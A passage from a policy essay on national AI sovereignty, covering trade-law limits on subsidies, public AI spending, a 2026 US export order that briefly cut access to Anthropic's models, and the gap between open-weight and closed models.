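| Grants for data centres, or free computing time for start-ups | No subsidies agreement applies |
| Paying a company to train a national model | No subsidies agreement applies |
| Grants for a chip factory | Legal, but others may respond if it harms them |
| Grants for a chip factory on condition that it exports | Banned, except for the poorest members |
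| Cheap power for data centres that use home-made chips | Apparently banned |
| Tariffs on imported chips and computers | Banned for those that signed the 1996 agreement |

Several Chinese provinces already offer the cheap power in the fifth row. The ban on export conditions is the most awkward for defenders of the rules, because such conditions made South Korea's policy work. A government that supported a chipmaker on the same terms would break the agreement. It could, however, make cheap computing time conditional on a model's foreign sales, since no similar ban covers services.

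The rules are also hard to enforce. In 2018 the United States brought a case against several Indian export subsidies, including one for electronics factories. A panel ruled the next year that India had become too rich for the exemption and that most of the subsidies were illegal. India appealed, but the WTO's appeal court stopped working that December because Washington had been blocking new appointments, so the ruling never took effect.

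Trade rules leave governments less room to require technology transfer. WTO members may not require a foreign investor to buy local parts. The WTO has no general ban on asking investors to share technology, but when China joined in 2001 it promised not to make approval of investments depend on such sharing. The agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, or requiring companies to keep their computers in the country. A country that signs such terms gives up much of its power to make OpenAI or Google share technology with local firms.

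Governments have more freedom on copyright. Japan and Singapore allow copying for machine learning, and the poorest WTO members do not have to apply most WTO intellectual property rules until 2034.

Washington has directly punished a follower's subsidies in at least one case. In December 2025, the US trade representative ruled that China's state support for older types of chip was unreasonable and announced new tariffs from June 2027. By then, the United States had set aside $39 billion for its own chip factories. The case concerns chips for cars and appliances more than AI, but it meets the denial test more clearly than anything Washington has said about European regulation.

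### What other governments are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta are spending at least $600 billion this year, or about $1.6 billion a day. The public programmes look small beside that:

| Programme | Amount | Equivalent in the four companies' spending |
|---|---|---|
| India's national AI mission, over five years | $1.25 billion | under a day |
| Britain's AI fund and hardware plan | £1.6 billion | just over a day |
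| Saudi Arabia's planned AI venture fund | $10 billion | 6 days |
| EU's planned "gigafactories" | €20 billion | about 2 weeks |

The EU plans up to five of these gigafactories, which are very large data centres for training models, and expects private investors to pay for much of them. Money alone has not worked well for Europe before. The 2023 Chips Act aimed for Europe to make a fifth of the world's chips by 2030, but the Commission forecasts 11.7%.

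India's programme is cheaper and perhaps better designed. It rents out some 38,000 chips at a subsidised price of about 75 cents an hour each. If the market price is $3, a start-up that needs a million chip-hours pays $750,000 instead of $3 million. The government has also picked companies, including Sarvam, to build models for Indian languages.

The Gulf states have plenty of money and energy, but they need Washington's permission to buy advanced chips more than anything else. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, and the Emirati company G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each.

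Britain has a £500 million fund for AI companies and a £1.1 billion hardware plan that the government describes as public and private investment. The largest item in the plan is a £750 million supercomputer. If each chip costs $50,000, a guess that includes its share of the building, that would buy about 20,000 Blackwell chips. They would have about a seventh of the computing power Amazon had installed for Anthropic by October 2025. In theory, they could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in under three days, but researchers across the country will be sharing the machine.

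The benefit to Britain is less certain. The fund's conditions are the opposite of South Korea's. A campaign group that wants tougher conditions reported in the New Statesman that, according to official replies to its freedom-of-information requests, more than a third of the companies the fund backed were American-owned, and the government had attached no conditions to stop them moving abroad or selling themselves to a larger company. The programme's listed achievements also include a partnership with Anthropic. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warned in 2025 that Britain's deals with large technology companies give it access without building its own skills, and risk "managed dependence".

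### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. The two models have the same underlying abilities, but Fable has more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to selected organisations. The next day a well-known user claimed on X to have jailbroken Fable, or bypassed its safeguards. On Friday the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model.

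The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic could not easily separate the customers of a shared service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone and called the order disproportionate. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, describes it as the first export control on particular models, whereas earlier controls covered chips and other hardware. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that such an order could also apply to company software that automatically sends requests to a restricted model, if foreign employees use that software.

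Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to Stan (2026), in *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the US government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies in late June, and lifted the controls on Fable on June 30. Anthropic agreed to let federal officials test its later models before release. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (Information Matters, 2026) reports a similar hold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which lasted twelve days and ended on July 9. The law firm CMS, citing Reuters, noted that many large British banks were still waiting for Mythos in July while American ones had it.

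The immediate harm was small. British customers lost a model they had been able to use for three days, but could still buy OpenAI's models and Anthropic's older ones. Americans lost access for just as long. The episode mattered because it showed that an ally had no say. A committee of MPs reported on July 7 that Britain had "no coherent strategic framework" for technological sovereignty. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that the country could see its access "cut off at the whim of its partners", as eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* reported.

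In August the Cabinet Office told the business department to assess urgently how much losing access to the most advanced models would harm the economy and national security, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026). The review was due to finish within weeks. Access became a problem again in September, when the *Financial Times* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had not been offered Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Dacombe's *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026). The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had usually received them before release.

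Officials suspected the White House, and IPPR's *Locked in*, a November report from a British think tank, says that the United States had asked laboratories to withhold new models from the institute. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing *The Telegraph*, reports that by October 11 the White House had reversed a decision to block British testing. Anthropic may share some responsibility, because it does sometimes refuse the administration's requests. Politico reported that its chief executive had earlier resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

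The June order came from fear of misuse and hurt a leading American developer. None of this was a plan to hold back British industry. But the order gives other governments a strong reason to want a model that Washington cannot switch off. That is a better argument for supporting a national developer than most infant-industry arguments.

### How far behind the alternatives are

No one can switch off an open-weight model once a country has copied it. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The gap is wider if one counts models that the laboratories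 have finished but not released, and the figures do not predict who will still be publishing weights next year.

Two servers with eight H100 chips each can run such a model. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.AI's GLM-5.4, fills about 750 gigabytes if each parameter takes one byte. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the sixteen chips can hold the model and leave room for its users' text. The servers would cost perhaps $600,000, which a ministry or a large hospital group can afford. Serving a whole country takes thousands of chips, but that still costs far less than training a model.

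The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's 2025 count of known AI supercomputers found about 75% of their computing power in the United States, 15% in China and 10% elsewhere. Countries also don't necessarily control the computing power they host. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimate that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control of about 0.1%, with the rest dependent on companies or governments elsewhere.

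That dependence has already hurt individuals. After Washington sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court in 2025, its chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email, though Microsoft says it never cut off the court itself. A Canadian judge at the court reportedly lost Google and Amazon accounts. Matthias Bauer of the European Centre for International Political Economy doubts that the Trump administration would ever shut off a whole country's services. A shutoff would certainly be expensive for American companies, but the June order was expensive for Anthropic too.

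Private funding is just as concentrated. Of the 50 companies on *Forbes*' 2026 list of promising private AI firms, 44 are American and one, Synthesia, is British, according to the House of Lords Library. OpenAI and Anthropic had raised about 80% of the total funding for companies on the list.

### China and everyone else

China can cope with losing access to foreign AI models in a way that Britain cannot, because Alibaba and Baidu had replacements to offer when OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024. A country that copied China's subsidies would still lack its huge home market and rich internet companies.

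France's Mistral is behind the leading Chinese developers, but it gives French officials a domestic alternative if Washington repeats the June order. Canada has Cohere, but most countries have no such developer and rely on what others sell or give away.

For other governments, the best alternative to American models today is usually Chinese, just as Chinese loans are the alternative for governments that dislike the World Bank's terms. Washington is trying to discourage the use of Chinese models, partly through an AI exports programme meant to displace them. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have had allied countries ban some of them. If that pressure worked, other countries would lose the free Chinese models as well as guaranteed access to American ones. An open-weight model from an American company would solve much of the problem, and Washington's own plans for one could help Britain or Brazil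 as much as American start-ups.

The think tanks that have studied Britain's choices mostly agree that it should not try to compete alone. Chatham House wants Britain to have enough computing power at home to run essential services, and to develop a shared set of tools with other mid-sized countries. IPPR doubts that Britain could control a chokepoint by itself and also recommends pooling resources with other countries. Pooling would give a dozen governments with similar worries a good open-weight model, the people to adapt it and the chips to run it, at a price they can pay together, though it would not soon produce a rival to Anthropic.

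Ereli, drawing on the UN Development Programme, reports that about 5% of people in many low-income countries use AI, against two-thirds or more in rich ones. The main obstacles are unreliable electricity, poor internet connections, and a shortage of engineers and capital, so lifting every American restriction would change very little for poor countries. Ereli supports a proposal for an international fund to pay for computing power and data, modelled on Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries.
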